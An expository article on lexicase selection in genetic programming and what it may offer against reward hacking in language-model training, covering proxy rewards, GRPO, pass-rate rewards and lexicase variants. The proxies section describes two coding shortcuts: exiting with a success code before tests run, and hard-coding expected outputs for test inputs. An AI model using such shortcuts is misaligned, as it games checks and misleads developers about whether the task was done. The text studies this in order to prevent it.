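# Judging case by case instead of by average: lexicase selection and reward hacking

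## Proxies, cases and the averaging of scores

Lexicase selection is a method for choosing among candidate solutions in genetic programming, a technique in which computer programs evolve through variation and selection. Most selection methods compare candidates' average scores, but lexicase selection compares candidates on one test at a time, in random order. Reward hacking occurs when a system being optimized earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Lexicase selection is relevant to reward hacking because genetic programming and language model training both tend to combine many separate results into one number, and a candidate can raise that number by doing very well on some results while failing on others.

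### Proxies and reward hacking

Training by trial and error needs a measure of success that a computer can evaluate thousands of times. Such a measure is called a proxy because it stands in for a goal nobody can compute directly. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish the proxy reward from the true reward, which is the actual and often hidden quality of an output. Reward hacking, or proxy exploitation, is raising the measured score in ways that do not serve the goal.

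A unit test, for example, runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the output with the right answer. Suppose a language model must write a function that checks whether a list contains a given sublist, and earns a reward when the tests pass. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models in a vulnerable training environment, describes two shortcuts. The function can exit the program with the code for success before any test checks its output. Or it can check whether the input is one of the test inputs and, if so, return the expected output. Either way, the model earns the reward with a function that can't find a sublist. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that training then strengthens the shortcut just as it would a real solution, because the reward only partly specifies the goal. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model from Xiaomi, describes a tendency toward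 reward hacking in the developers' early experiments.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Call the behaviour of the system its policy; for a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses. Write $J(\pi)$ for the reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

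$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

so that a move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress and is a loss.

Their example is a cleaning robot. The attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, and the proxy gives 1 point for each clean room. A robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom scores 2 on the proxy, and one that cleans only the kitchen scores 1, although the owner values the first result at 2.5 and the second at 3. (With a kitchen worth 2, the same proxy would be safe.) The proxy works for each room separately, since cleaning any room raises both the proxy score and the value to the owner. The problem arises when the scores are added, because two less valuable rooms can then outweigh the kitchen.

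Safe proxies are rare under this definition. Expected reward is linear: it is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues used this to prove that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every pair of policies identically. For a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that fits neither case does exist, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies as a correction. The definition is very strict, because a single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test that starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that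 base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

The damage from optimizing a proxy often comes late. Khalaf and colleagues studied best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model produces *n* responses and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. As *n* grows, the true reward can rise at first and then fall while the proxy score keeps rising, because the selected response is increasingly likely to be one whose proxy score is too high. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, model the simplest version as a measure equal to the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Averaging is a reasonable defence here because independent errors on many cases partly cancel, and any method that abandons the average loses some of that protection.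 But averaging does nothing against what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, which includes a teacher altering grades and the early exit from the unit tests.

### Cases and score vectors

Most of these proxies consist of separately scored items, called cases. A case can be a test input, a comparison between two responses, a criterion in a grading list, or one component of a reward. A candidate's score vector lists its result on each case. An aggregated score is a single number computed from that vector, usually its mean or a weighted sum.

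*A Comprehensive Survey on Lexicase Selection* (Geiger, Schweim and colleagues, 2026) includes an example with a small population of programs and four cases. Three of those programs, relabelled here, are enough to show the effect of taking the mean. The numbers are errors, so lower is better.

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 |
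| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.75 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.25 |

An optimizer that receives only the last column cannot distinguish A from B, because that column doesn't show that B is better on case 2 and worse on case 3. This is why *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) describes the compressed score as "a heavy loss of information". The mean also permits compensation, in which gains on some cases make up for failure on another. B's smaller error on case 2 offsets its extra error on case 3, one for one. A program with errors of 0, 0, 0 and 7 would also score 1.75. Weighting the cases changes how much a gain on one offsets a loss on another, but it still permits compensation.

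One way to compare candidates without weighing errors on different cases against each other is to check whether one beats another outright. A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on every case and better on at least one. All three programs in the table are Pareto-optimal, including C, which has by far the worst mean but the lowest error on case 4. C is a specialist, meaning that it is best on some cases but poor on average. The Pareto test therefore eliminates no program in this population, and picking a winner requires another rule.

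No treatment of the score vector can repair a second kind of loss. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking partly to compression, in which very different behaviours receive the same score. Its example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed evaluator rates equally. Keeping the vector would help if the evaluator scored the steps of the argument as separate cases and then averaged them, but not if it scored only the final answer, because the vector would then have just one entry.

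### Genetic programming and tournament selection

Genetic programming starts from a population of random programs. The system runs each one on the cases and scores the results. It then chooses parents and varies them to make new programs. Crossover swaps randomly chosen pieces between two programs, and mutation replaces a piece with a new random one. The offspring form the next generation, and the process repeats. *HOUDINI* (2018) evolves programs with neural components this way, with the added rule that a replacement must have the same data type as the piece it replaces.

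Parent selection determines which programs pass their code on to the next generation. The common baseline is tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and keeps the one with the best aggregated score. *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026) explains that tournament size controls selection pressure, with small tournaments close to random choice and large ones increasingly favouring the best programs. In a population of 100 with no ties, a tournament of seven draws, with repeats allowed, selects the best program about 7% of the time, compared with 1% under random choice. The worst program wins only if all seven draws land on it, a chance of one in 10¹⁴.

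Program C from the table would lose every tournament that included A or B. Whether that matters depends on what case 4 tests. Geiger and colleagues retell an example about evolving a calculator from Lee Spector, a computer scientist who introduced lexicase selection. Evolution is very unlikely to find addition, subtraction and multiplication at once, but it might find them one at a time. A program that adds perfectly and fails at everything else has a poor mean, so a tournament tends to discard it, and the working code for addition may be lost with it. Spector, Ding and Boldi (2023) add in *Particularity* that the number of cases for each skill can vary and that the designer may not know which cases belong together. The mean then weights each skill by how many cases test it, even though nobody chose those weights.

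### Reinforcement learning for language models

Much of a language model's later training also works by comparing candidates, although language models are not usually evolved in populations. In reinforcement learning, the model samples several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

For code and mathematics the reward can come from a checker, such as a set of unit tests or a comparison with a known answer. Where no checker exists, developers often use a reward model, a model that has learned from preferences to give responses a numerical score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic order of work: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's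 scores. The usual fit assumes that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a larger gap means a surer preference. A third source is the rubric, a list of written criteria for a given prompt. A judge model checks each criterion, and in the set-up of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) its yes-or-no verdicts form a vector before a weighted sum turns them into one reward.

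The update needs to know which rewards count as high. Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the language model, to estimate the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the other responses to the same prompt instead. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

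Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Other terms in the objective limit how much the model can change in one step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five answers to one mathematics problem. Three are right and earn 1, and two are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each right answer has an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. According to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), GRPO and the older method PPO are now the typical choices for training on mathematics and code. Like tournament selection, GRPO uses one number per candidate.

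### Where the averages enter

One kind of averaging is over the cases within a single response. If a programming problem has $K$ tests, and $s_k(y)$ is 1 when program $y$ passes test $k$ and 0 otherwise, the pass-rate reward is the mean of the score vector, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k(y)$. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example of compensation under this reward in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. The task is to compute a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. A brute-force program that relied on dividing enormous integers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. It could receive a larger advantage than a more promising program that passed fewer tests because of a logical error.

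Li and colleagues found similar cases among 392 tasks on which no sampled program passed every test. A judge model labeled each failed program as either close to a correct solution or a wrong approach. Both kinds occurred in 318 tasks, and in 36.5% of those the best wrong approach had a higher pass rate than the best near-solution. In 57.4% of all 392 tasks, GRPO would have reinforced at least one wrong approach while suppressing at least one near-solution. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the labels come from a language model.

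One alternative is to reward only programs that pass every test, so that passing one test can't make up for failing another. But when all the sampled programs fail at least one test, every reward and every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Partial credit avoids some of these cases, yet Li and colleagues found no reliable benefit from it across three base models. In their main experiment, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning, but by the end 40.9% of single attempts succeeded, against 40.6% under the all-or-nothing reward. With 16 attempts per problem, the all-or-nothing reward did better, at 57.6% against 55.6%. Averaged partial credit gave the model more feedback, but that feedback didn't guide it more reliably toward correct programs.

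Adding up different rewards causes a related problem. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three responses and two rewards. Two of the responses earn only the first reward and the other earns only the second, so every total is 1. GRPO then gives all three an advantage of zero, although one earned a different reward from the others. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that GRPO cannot distinguish reward vectors with the same weighted sum.

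Training also averages across prompts. The objective is the expected reward over the distribution of prompts, and each update in the experiments of Li and colleagues pooled 64 problems with 16 responses each. GRPO compares responses only within their own prompt, which stops easy prompts from setting the standard for hard ones, but the update still adds the contributions of all 64. It can therefore reinforce a change in behaviour that helps on fifty problems and hurts on fourteen. Reward models are fitted before this training begins, by minimizing the mean error over many human comparisons, so a small class of comparisons that a model always gets wrong may barely affect that mean.

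Case-wise selection would remove some of these averages but leave the cases unchanged. It could plausibly select against the brute-force program, which failed 16% of its tests, but it has no obvious way to select against the early exit, which passes every test. Does reward hacking become harder if gains on other cases can no longer make up for a failure?

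## How lexicase selection chooses, and its variants

Spector's 2012 paper *Assessment of Problem Modality by Differential Performance of Lexicase Selection* introduced lexicase selection for modal problems, which require a program to do qualitatively different things in different circumstances. One motivating example was a geometry calculator, which receives the name of a formula and must compute the matching perimeter, area, surface area or volume. The formulas share parts, such as factors of π, so code that works for one shape may help with another. The arithmetic calculator described earlier is a simpler example of this kind of problem.

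In *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014) extended the method to a broader class of problems, which they call uncompromising. A problem is uncompromising if a program counts as a solution only when no other program has a lower error on any case. Most ordinary programming tasks are uncompromising, because a function that passes 99 of 100 tests still has a bug. Their contrasting example is a wind turbine controller, which some cases test in low wind and others in high wind. It may be impossible to do as well as possible in both, so some compromise is reasonable.

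### Filtering one case at a time

The algorithm selects one parent in four steps:

1. Put every program in the pool and shuffle the cases into a random order.
2. Take the next case, find the lowest error that any program still in the pool has on it, and discard every program with a higher error.
3. If only one program remains, select it. If several remain and there are unused cases, repeat step 2.
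4. If the cases run out first, select one of the remaining programs at random.

The system shuffles the test cases again for each further parent. It can store the programs' errors once per generation and look them up in each selection, so it does not have to rerun the programs.

The name comes from lexicographic order, the dictionary order that sorts words by their first letter and uses later letters only to break ties. Lexicase selection uses cases the way a dictionary uses letters, but puts them in a new random order for each selection. Spector and colleagues point out that every subset of the cases will sometimes come before all the others, so a program that excels on an unusual combination has some chance of becoming a parent. That chance falls quickly as the combination grows. With 100 cases, a given case comes first in one selection in 100, and a given pair fills the first two places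 in one selection in 4,950.

### A worked example

Programs A, B and C from the earlier table belong to a population of five that Geiger and colleagues use to illustrate the method. The table below adds the other two and shows each program's probability of winning a single selection. The tournament draws two programs, with repeats allowed, and breaks ties at random.

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Mean error | Tournament of two | Lexicase |
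|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 | 0.28 | 0.167 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 0.28 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.25 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.12 | 0.333 |

If the shuffle puts case 4 first, the algorithm discards every program except C, which has the lowest error on that case. This happens in a quarter of all selections, even though C has by far the worst mean error. If case 1 comes first, the algorithm discards only C, because the other four programs all have an error of 0. It then compares those four on the next case, and if that is case 2, it selects E.

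B never wins, although it ties with A and D for the best mean. Case 1 is the only one on which B matches the lowest error in the population, so any other first case eliminates it immediately. If case 1 comes first, B reaches the second round but loses to E on case 2, to A and D on case 3, or to D on case 4. B is second best on case 2 and never far behind on the others, but neither helps it under lexicase selection.

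Lexicase selection chooses parents, but a different rule can choose the final answer, so the user may not end up with C even when C succeeds in selection. In *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and ϵ-lexicase selection* (2017), La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues selected parents case by case but returned the program with the lowest mean squared error at the end of each run. C's value in such a run depends on whether its descendants can combine its result on case 4 with better results on other cases.

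### The probability of selection

La Cava and colleagues derived a formula for the last column of the table. Let $S$ be the current pool and $U$ the set of unused cases. For a program $x$ in the pool, let $K_x$ be the cases in $U$ on which no other program in $S$ has a lower error. Let $S_k$ be the programs that would remain after filtering $S$ on case $k$. The probability that $x$ wins is

$$
L(x \mid S, U) =
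\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } |S| = 1,\\[2pt]
1/|S| & \text{if } |U| = 0,\\[2pt]
\dfrac{1}{|U|}\displaystyle\sum_{k \in K_x} L\big(x \mid S_k,\; U \setminus \{k\}\big) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The top line covers a program that is alone in the pool, and the middle line covers the random choice after the cases run out. In the bottom line, each case that could come next has probability $1/|U|$. Only the cases in $K_x$ leave $x$ in the pool, so the formula adds up the chances that $x$ wins from each of the smaller pools they produce.

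For program D, the cases in $K_D$ are 1 and 3 when the whole population is in the pool:

$$L(D) = \tfrac14\Big[L\big(D \mid \{A,B,D,E\}, \{2,3,4\}\big) + L\big(D \mid \{A,D\}, \{1,2,4\}\big)\Big].$$

In the pool of four, D has the lowest error on case 4 because C is gone, so D wins outright if that case comes next. If case 3 comes next, A and D remain, with cases 2 and 4 to go. A wins if case 2 comes first and D wins if case 4 does, so each has an even chance. If case 2 comes next, D loses to E. D's chance from this pool is therefore $\tfrac13(\tfrac12 + 1) = \tfrac12$. D's chance from the pool of A and D is also $\tfrac12$, because case 1 changes nothing, case 2 favours A and case 4 favours D. D's total chance of being selected is $\tfrac14(\tfrac12+\tfrac12) = 0.25$.

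The calculation shows that a program's chances depend on which rivals remain when a case comes up. D becomes the best program on case 4 only after C is eliminated. This dependence also makes the formula slow to use on a large population, although running the selection itself is much easier. Geiger and colleagues note that computing the probabilities is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every population.

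The number of cases limits how many kinds of program can become parents. With only two cases there are two possible orders, and each order leads to a single score vector, so the parents have at most two different score vectors between them. The same limit would apply to a rubric with two criteria. A very large number of cases causes a different problem, because each generation includes only so many selections. With $T$ cases and $N$ selections, the probability that a given case comes first at least once is

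$$1 - \left(\frac{T-1}{T}\right)^{N}.$$

La Cava and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 selections and 1,433 cases, each case has about a one-half chance of never coming first. In a typical generation, about half the cases would therefore never come first, and a specialist that is best only on one of those cases could not become a parent.

### A tolerance for near-ties

The strict rule works poorly when errors are real numbers. In symbolic regression, for instance, evolution searches for a formula that fits a set of data points. Two different formulas almost never have exactly the same error on a point, so the first case usually eliminates all but one formula and the other cases have no influence. The parent is then whichever formula came closest to one data point, which may contain a measurement error.

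ε-lexicase selection keeps every program whose error is close enough to the best. If $e_k(x)$ is the error of program $x$ on case $k$ and $e_k^*$ is the lowest error on that case, $x$ stays in the pool when

$$e_k(x) \le e_k^* + \varepsilon_k, \qquad \varepsilon_k = \operatorname{median}_x \big|\,e_k(x) - \operatorname{median}(e_k)\,\big|.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon_k$ is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the errors from their own median. Suppose five programs have errors of 1.0, 1.2, 1.8, 2.1 and 9.0 on some case. The median is 1.8, the distances from it are 0.8, 0.6, 0, 0.3 and 7.2, and the median of those distances is 0.6. Two programs survive because their errors are within 0.6 of the best error, 1.0. The tolerance would be the same if the worst error were 900. The standard deviation is about 3 because of one very bad result, and a tolerance of that size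 would have let four programs survive.

The formula sets the tolerance for each case automatically. The tolerance is large early in a run, when errors vary widely, and shrinks as the population converges. It helps with graded scores, such as those of a reward model, but makes no difference on pass/fail cases such as unit tests. If a failure counts as an error of 1, then ε is 0, or one half when the pool is evenly split, and neither value is large enough to keep a failing program alongside a passing one.

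The method has three forms, which differ in when they compute the two quantities. Static ε-lexicase selection computes $e_k^*$ and $\varepsilon_k$ once per generation from the whole population, which turns every error into a pass or a fail before selection begins. If every program left in the pool has failed a case, that case eliminates none of them, even if one came much closer than the others. The semi-dynamic form keeps the tolerance fixed but measures from the lowest error in the current pool, so it can still separate those programs. The dynamic form recomputes both quantities before each filtering step. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the three perform similarly. In all three, a program can be selected without having the lowest error in the population on any case, which is impossible under the strict rule.

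### Batches of cases

Even when ties are common, lexicase selection often chooses a parent after only a few cases. A program that did well on those few by luck, or because their recorded answers contain errors, can then become a parent on weak evidence. Batch-lexicase selection divides the shuffled cases into groups of equal size and filters programs by their average error on each group. This restores some of the protection against noise that averaging over all the cases provides.

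Averaging again lets a good result on one case compensate for a bad result on another, but only if both cases are in the same batch. When the five programs are judged in batches of two, C never wins, because case 4 always shares its batch with a case on which C does badly. If cases 1 and 4 form the opening batch, for example, C has a total error of 3 and loses to D, which has 2. B, which could not win under the strict rule, now wins one selection in twelve, because its total on cases 2 and 3 ties with A's for the lowest. A batch of one case gives ordinary lexicase selection, and a batch containing every case gives selection by the mean. Batch size therefore sets how much compensation the method allows, and a designer who suspects that some cases are noisy has to weigh the protection of averaging against the loss of specialists.

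### Down-sampling

Running the programs usually takes more computation than comparing their results. Random down-sampling reduces that computation by drawing a new random subset of the cases each generation, running every program on that subset only, and applying lexicase selection to the results. If the subset contains a fraction $r$ of the cases, the same number of program runs can evaluate $1/r$ times as many candidates. For example, a system that uses a tenth of its cases can run for ten times as many generations or keep a population ten times as large.

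The subset changes each generation, so the population still faces most of the cases over a whole run. Spector and colleagues suggest that this rapid change does little harm because many cases are nearly synonymous, meaning that mostly the same programs pass them. A new subset is then likely to contain close substitutes for the cases that dropped out. A rare case has no substitute, so random down-sampling weakens the protection of specialists. When the system samples a tenth of the cases, a given case is missing from ten successive generations about 35% of the time, and throughout that period a program that is best only on that case looks bad.

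Ryan Boldi and colleagues designed informed down-sampling to keep unusual cases in the sample. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the method lists every program's result on each case and measures the distance between the lists. If each program performs the same on two cases, the distance between those cases is zero, and including both would be redundant. The method then builds a sample of cases that are far apart, for example by starting with one case and repeatedly adding the case farthest from all those already in the sample.

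Measuring the distances requires running programs on all the cases, and doing that for every program would cancel the saving. Informed down-sampling therefore uses only some of the programs and updates the distances every few generations. Spector and colleagues report runs that used 1% of the parents and updated the distances as rarely as every 100 generations.

Preferring unusual cases can also mean picking faulty ones, because a data point with a wrong answer produces a pattern of results unlike any other. Geiger and colleagues mention a later version that first removes a small percentage of the cases with the worst total error. This handles gross outliers, but it may also remove some of the cases that specialists need, because a valid case that almost no program can solve yet also has a high total error.

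### Running time

The comparisons also take time. Selecting one parent from $N$ programs on $T$ cases requires looking up at most $NT$ errors, when every program stays in the pool to the end. A generation needs about $N$ parents, so the worst case is $O(N^2T)$, meaning that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to $N^2T$. Tournament selection adds up each program's errors once, which takes $O(NT)$ steps, and then compares only a few sums in each tournament. For 1,000 programs and 100 cases, lexicase selection takes on the order of 100 million steps at worst, and tournament selection on the order of 100,000.

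Lexicase selection rarely needs that many, because populations are usually diverse. If the whole population behaves identically, every case produces a tie, and the algorithm goes through all the cases without eliminating a single program. If each case removes half the pool, the number of look-ups is $N + N/2 + N/4 + \dots$, which stays below $2N$ however many cases there are. Helmuth, Lengler and La Cava (2022), in *Population Diversity Leads to Short Running Times of Lexicase Selection*, defined a measure of diversity and proved that a high value reduces the running time of one selection from $O(NT)$ to $O(N+T)$. A whole generation then takes $O(N(N+T))$, or on the order of a million steps in the example above. Implementations can also group programs with identical score vectors and keep one representative of each group, which removes the ties that no case could break.

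The running time of lexicase selection varies with the task. In *Epsilon-Lexicase Selection for Regression* (2019), whole runs with four versions of ε-lexicase selection took between 82% and 120% as long as runs with tournament selection. In *DALex* (Ni, Ding and Spector, 2024), lexicase selection came much closer to the worst case when applied to a population of four neural networks that classified images. Late in training, the networks labeled nearly every training image correctly, so most images eliminated none of them. Runs took about 29 hours with the more accurate of two network designs and 11 hours with the other. The same slowdown could affect any set of candidates that pass almost all their tests, including a group of responses from a well-trained language model.

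### Plexicase

Plexicase, short for probabilistic lexicase selection, avoids the repeated filtering by estimating each program's chance of winning and then drawing all the parents from that distribution. Ding, Pantridge and Spector (2023), in *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection*, begin by removing every program that is not the best on any case, along with every program that another one beats outright. Let $E(x)$ be the number of cases on which a remaining program $x$ has the best result, ties included, and let $B_k$ be the remaining programs with the best result on case $k$. The estimate is

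$$P(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k:\,x \in B_k} \frac{E(x)}{\sum_{y \in B_k} E(y)}.$$

Each case contributes an equal share of the selection probability, which is split among the programs tied for best on that case according to how many cases each is best on overall. This replaces the later rounds of filtering with the guess that a program with more best results is more likely to win the tie.

For the five programs, the guess is exactly right for C, at 0.25, and close for E, at 0.32 against a true 0.333. It gives A and D 0.20 each, although their true chances are 0.167 and 0.25, and it gives B 0.036 instead of 0. B gets a nonzero guess because it passes both initial checks: it ties for the best result on case 1, and no single program beats it outright. The formula does not account for the fact that some rival always eliminates B in the second round.

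Ding and colleagues compared the parents that lexicase and plexicase selection chose from the same populations. On four of seven programming problems, the overlap was above 80%, and plexicase ran up to ten times as fast. Unlike lexicase, plexicase also lets users adjust selection by raising every probability to a power $\alpha$ and rescaling. Selection favours the likeliest parents more strongly when $\alpha$ is above 1 and spreads more evenly when $\alpha$ is below 1.

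### DALex

DALex, short for Diversely Aggregated Lexicase selection, goes back to adding up each program's errors. For each selection, it draws a new random weight for every case and selects the program with the lowest weighted sum of errors.

A weighted sum can reproduce lexicase selection if the weights differ enough in size. Suppose the random order is case 1, case 3, case 2, case 4, and the weights for these cases are 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. With leading zeros included, the weighted sums are 0223 for A, 0313 for B, 2551 for C, 0232 for D and 0603 for E. Because every error in the table is a single digit, the digits of each sum are that program's errors in the chosen order. Finding the smallest sum means comparing the digits from left to right and moving on only when they tie. Lexicase selection compares the errors in the same way, so both methods select A. Weighted sums generally allow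 compensation, but here each case has so much more weight than the later ones that no gain on them could make up for one extra point of error.

Ni and colleagues obtain such weights by drawing a number $z_k$ for each case from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, then setting

$$w_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponential turns moderate differences between the $z_k$ into enormous ratios between the weights. With $\sigma = 20$, the difference between two draws has a standard deviation of about 28, and a difference of 28 makes one weight more than a trillion times the other. The parameter $\sigma$ is called the particularity pressure. As it increases without limit, the method becomes identical to lexicase selection. As it decreases, the weights become more equal and several cases can influence the same choice.

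Lower pressure can therefore replace the tolerance of ε-lexicase selection or the averaging of batches, and Ni and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 3 for symbolic regression. Lower pressure also lets well-rounded programs win. If case 2 counts double and the other cases count once, B wins with the lowest weighted sum, 8, compared with 9 for A and E, 10 for D and 18 for C.

To test how closely DALex follows lexicase selection, Ni and colleagues drew 50,000 parents per generation with each method while solving seven programming problems. With $\sigma = 20$, the two sets of selection probabilities were almost identical on five of the problems. DALex still needs on the order of $N^2T$ multiplications, but a computer can do them all as one matrix multiplication, which graphics processors perform very efficiently. In the image experiment, DALex reduced the 29 hours to about 9 with no loss of accuracy.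 Part of that gain came from using the processor more efficiently, since lexicase selection had been sending it the images one at a time.

Ni and colleagues conclude that tournament selection loses information because it adds up scores once, with the same weights for every selection, and not simply because it adds them up. C has a chance under DALex because some draws give case 4 nearly all the weight, whereas C always has the worst score under the plain mean. Training methods that accept only one number per candidate, such as GRPO, could in principle do the same by changing the weights between comparisons.

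## Theory: which exploits each scoring rule rewards

Under lexicase selection, a gain on a later case never makes up for a failure on an earlier one. Whether this makes reward hacking harder depends on which candidates win instead of those with the best average. Several theorems describe the winners using only their scores, so the theorems apply equally to candidates that exploit a faulty check and candidates that do the task.

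### The edges of the Pareto front

La Cava and colleagues proved that a candidate can win under strict lexicase selection only if it is Pareto-optimal within the current population and has the best result in that population on at least one case, alone or tied. They call such candidates boundaries of the Pareto set.

A winner must be best on some case because the first case removes every candidate that is not best on it. A winner must also be Pareto-optimal. Suppose a rival $y$ is at least as good as $x$ on every case and better on one. Then $y$ survives every case that $x$ survives, so $x$ is never alone in the pool, and the filtering continues until a case on which $y$ is better removes $x$.

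The argument applies when scores are fixed and the filter has no tolerance. The filter compares candidates only with the rest of the population, so if every program is poor, the winner is poor too.

A program can meet both conditions and still have no chance of winning, as program B does in the earlier population of five. An exact test comes from voting theory. *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) studies a procedure in which voters take turns in random order, each narrowing the remaining options to his or her favourites. This is strict lexicase selection if the voters are cases and the options are candidates. The test for whether $x$ can win is to pick any unused case on which $x$ is best among the candidates still in the pool, filter the pool on that case, and repeat. If cases remain but $x$ is best on none of them, $x$ can never win.

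B gets through case 1 and then fails this test. When several cases qualify, any of them can come next. If $x$ survives a case, the other survivors have exactly the same result on it, so the pool depends on which cases $x$ has survived, not on their order.

The theorem also rules out many candidates that a person might prefer. Shahbandegan and Dolson (2024), in *On the robustness of lexicase selection to contradictory objectives*, give the example of choosing a car by quality and price. Most buyers want something in between, but strict lexicase selection can return only the best car or the cheapest. They suspect that this matters less with a hundred criteria, because a population could hold only a small part of the Pareto front anyway and few users would want a perfect compromise. Developers of a language model may well want such a compromise, since they usually need a single response that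 is acceptable on every criterion.

ε-lexicase selection can reach the middle of the front. For the static and semi-dynamic forms, La Cava and colleagues proved a looser version of the theorem. A winner must come within the tolerance of the best result on at least one case. No rival may beat it by at least the tolerance on every case and by more than that on one. A candidate can therefore win even though another one beats it outright, provided that the margins are small.

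### Computing an exploit's chances

A designer who suspects a loophole might want to know how often a candidate that uses it would win. If no two candidates tie for best on any case, each candidate's probability of winning is the share of cases on which it is best (Aziz and Mestre, 2014, *Parametrized Algorithms for Random Serial Dictatorship*). Ties make this probability hard to calculate.

Dolson (2023), in *Calculating lexicase selection probabilities is NP-Hard*, shows this with a reduction, which turns a problem already known to be hard into a question about selection. The known problem is satisfiability, which asks whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. For example, the conditions "X1" and "not X1, or X2" both hold if X1 and X2 are true. Dolson builds a population in which the order of the cases represents an assignment of truth values. Each variable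 has one case for true and one for false, and whichever comes first removes the candidates representing the opposite value. Other cases represent the conditions, and one designated candidate can survive those cases only if the chosen values satisfy every condition. Other candidates win if a condition comes up before every variable has a value. The designated candidate therefore has a nonzero chance of being selected exactly when the conditions can all hold. A fast way to compute that chance would also solve satisfiability, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

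This construction needs the tolerance of ε-lexicase selection, because the designated candidate has to survive whichever value comes first. Dolson then translates it into strict lexicase selection and concludes that telling whether a candidate has any chance of being selected is hard there too. That conclusion conflicts with the quick test that Aziz and colleagues published ten years earlier, and both results could hold only if satisfiability were easy.

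Still, Aziz and colleagues proved that the exact probabilities are hard to compute under the strict rule, even for pass/fail cases such as unit tests. A program that fails $k$ tests which all its rivals pass can win only if other tests remove every rival before any of those $k$ comes up. Its probability of winning therefore depends on how many sets of tests would together remove all the rivals. Computing this probability for several values of $k$ and solving the resulting equations would give the number of such sets, and counting them is at least as hard as satisfiability.

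These results concern the worst case as the number of cases grows. Aziz and Mestre give an exact method whose running time grows with $mn2^n$ for $m$ candidates and $n$ cases. For 16 responses and a rubric of 10 criteria, that is about 160,000 steps, which a computer finishes in a moment. For 100 unit tests, $2^n$ alone is about $10^{30}$. The method is faster when many tests rank the candidates the same way. A designer can also estimate a candidate's probability of selection by running the selection many times. After 10,000 runs, the estimate for a candidate that wins a quarter of selections has a standard error of less than half a percentage point.

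### Cases that conflict

Unit tests seldom conflict, because fixing a function for one input rarely requires breaking it for another. Written criteria can conflict, as when one rewards brevity and another rewards detail. Shahbandegan and Dolson (2023), in *Theoretical Limits on the Success of Lexicase Selection Under Contradictory Objectives*, and their longer paper of 2024 examine an extreme version of this problem. Each candidate consists of $T$ whole numbers $v_1, \dots, v_T$, from 0 up to a limit, and its score on case $i$ is

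$$s_i = v_i - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j .$$

Raising any number improves one score and lowers all the others. With three cases, the numbers 4, 0, 0 give scores of 4, −4 and −4, and three zeros give 0 on every case. The zeros are a Pareto-optimal compromise, but they can't win once the population contains a specialist for each case.

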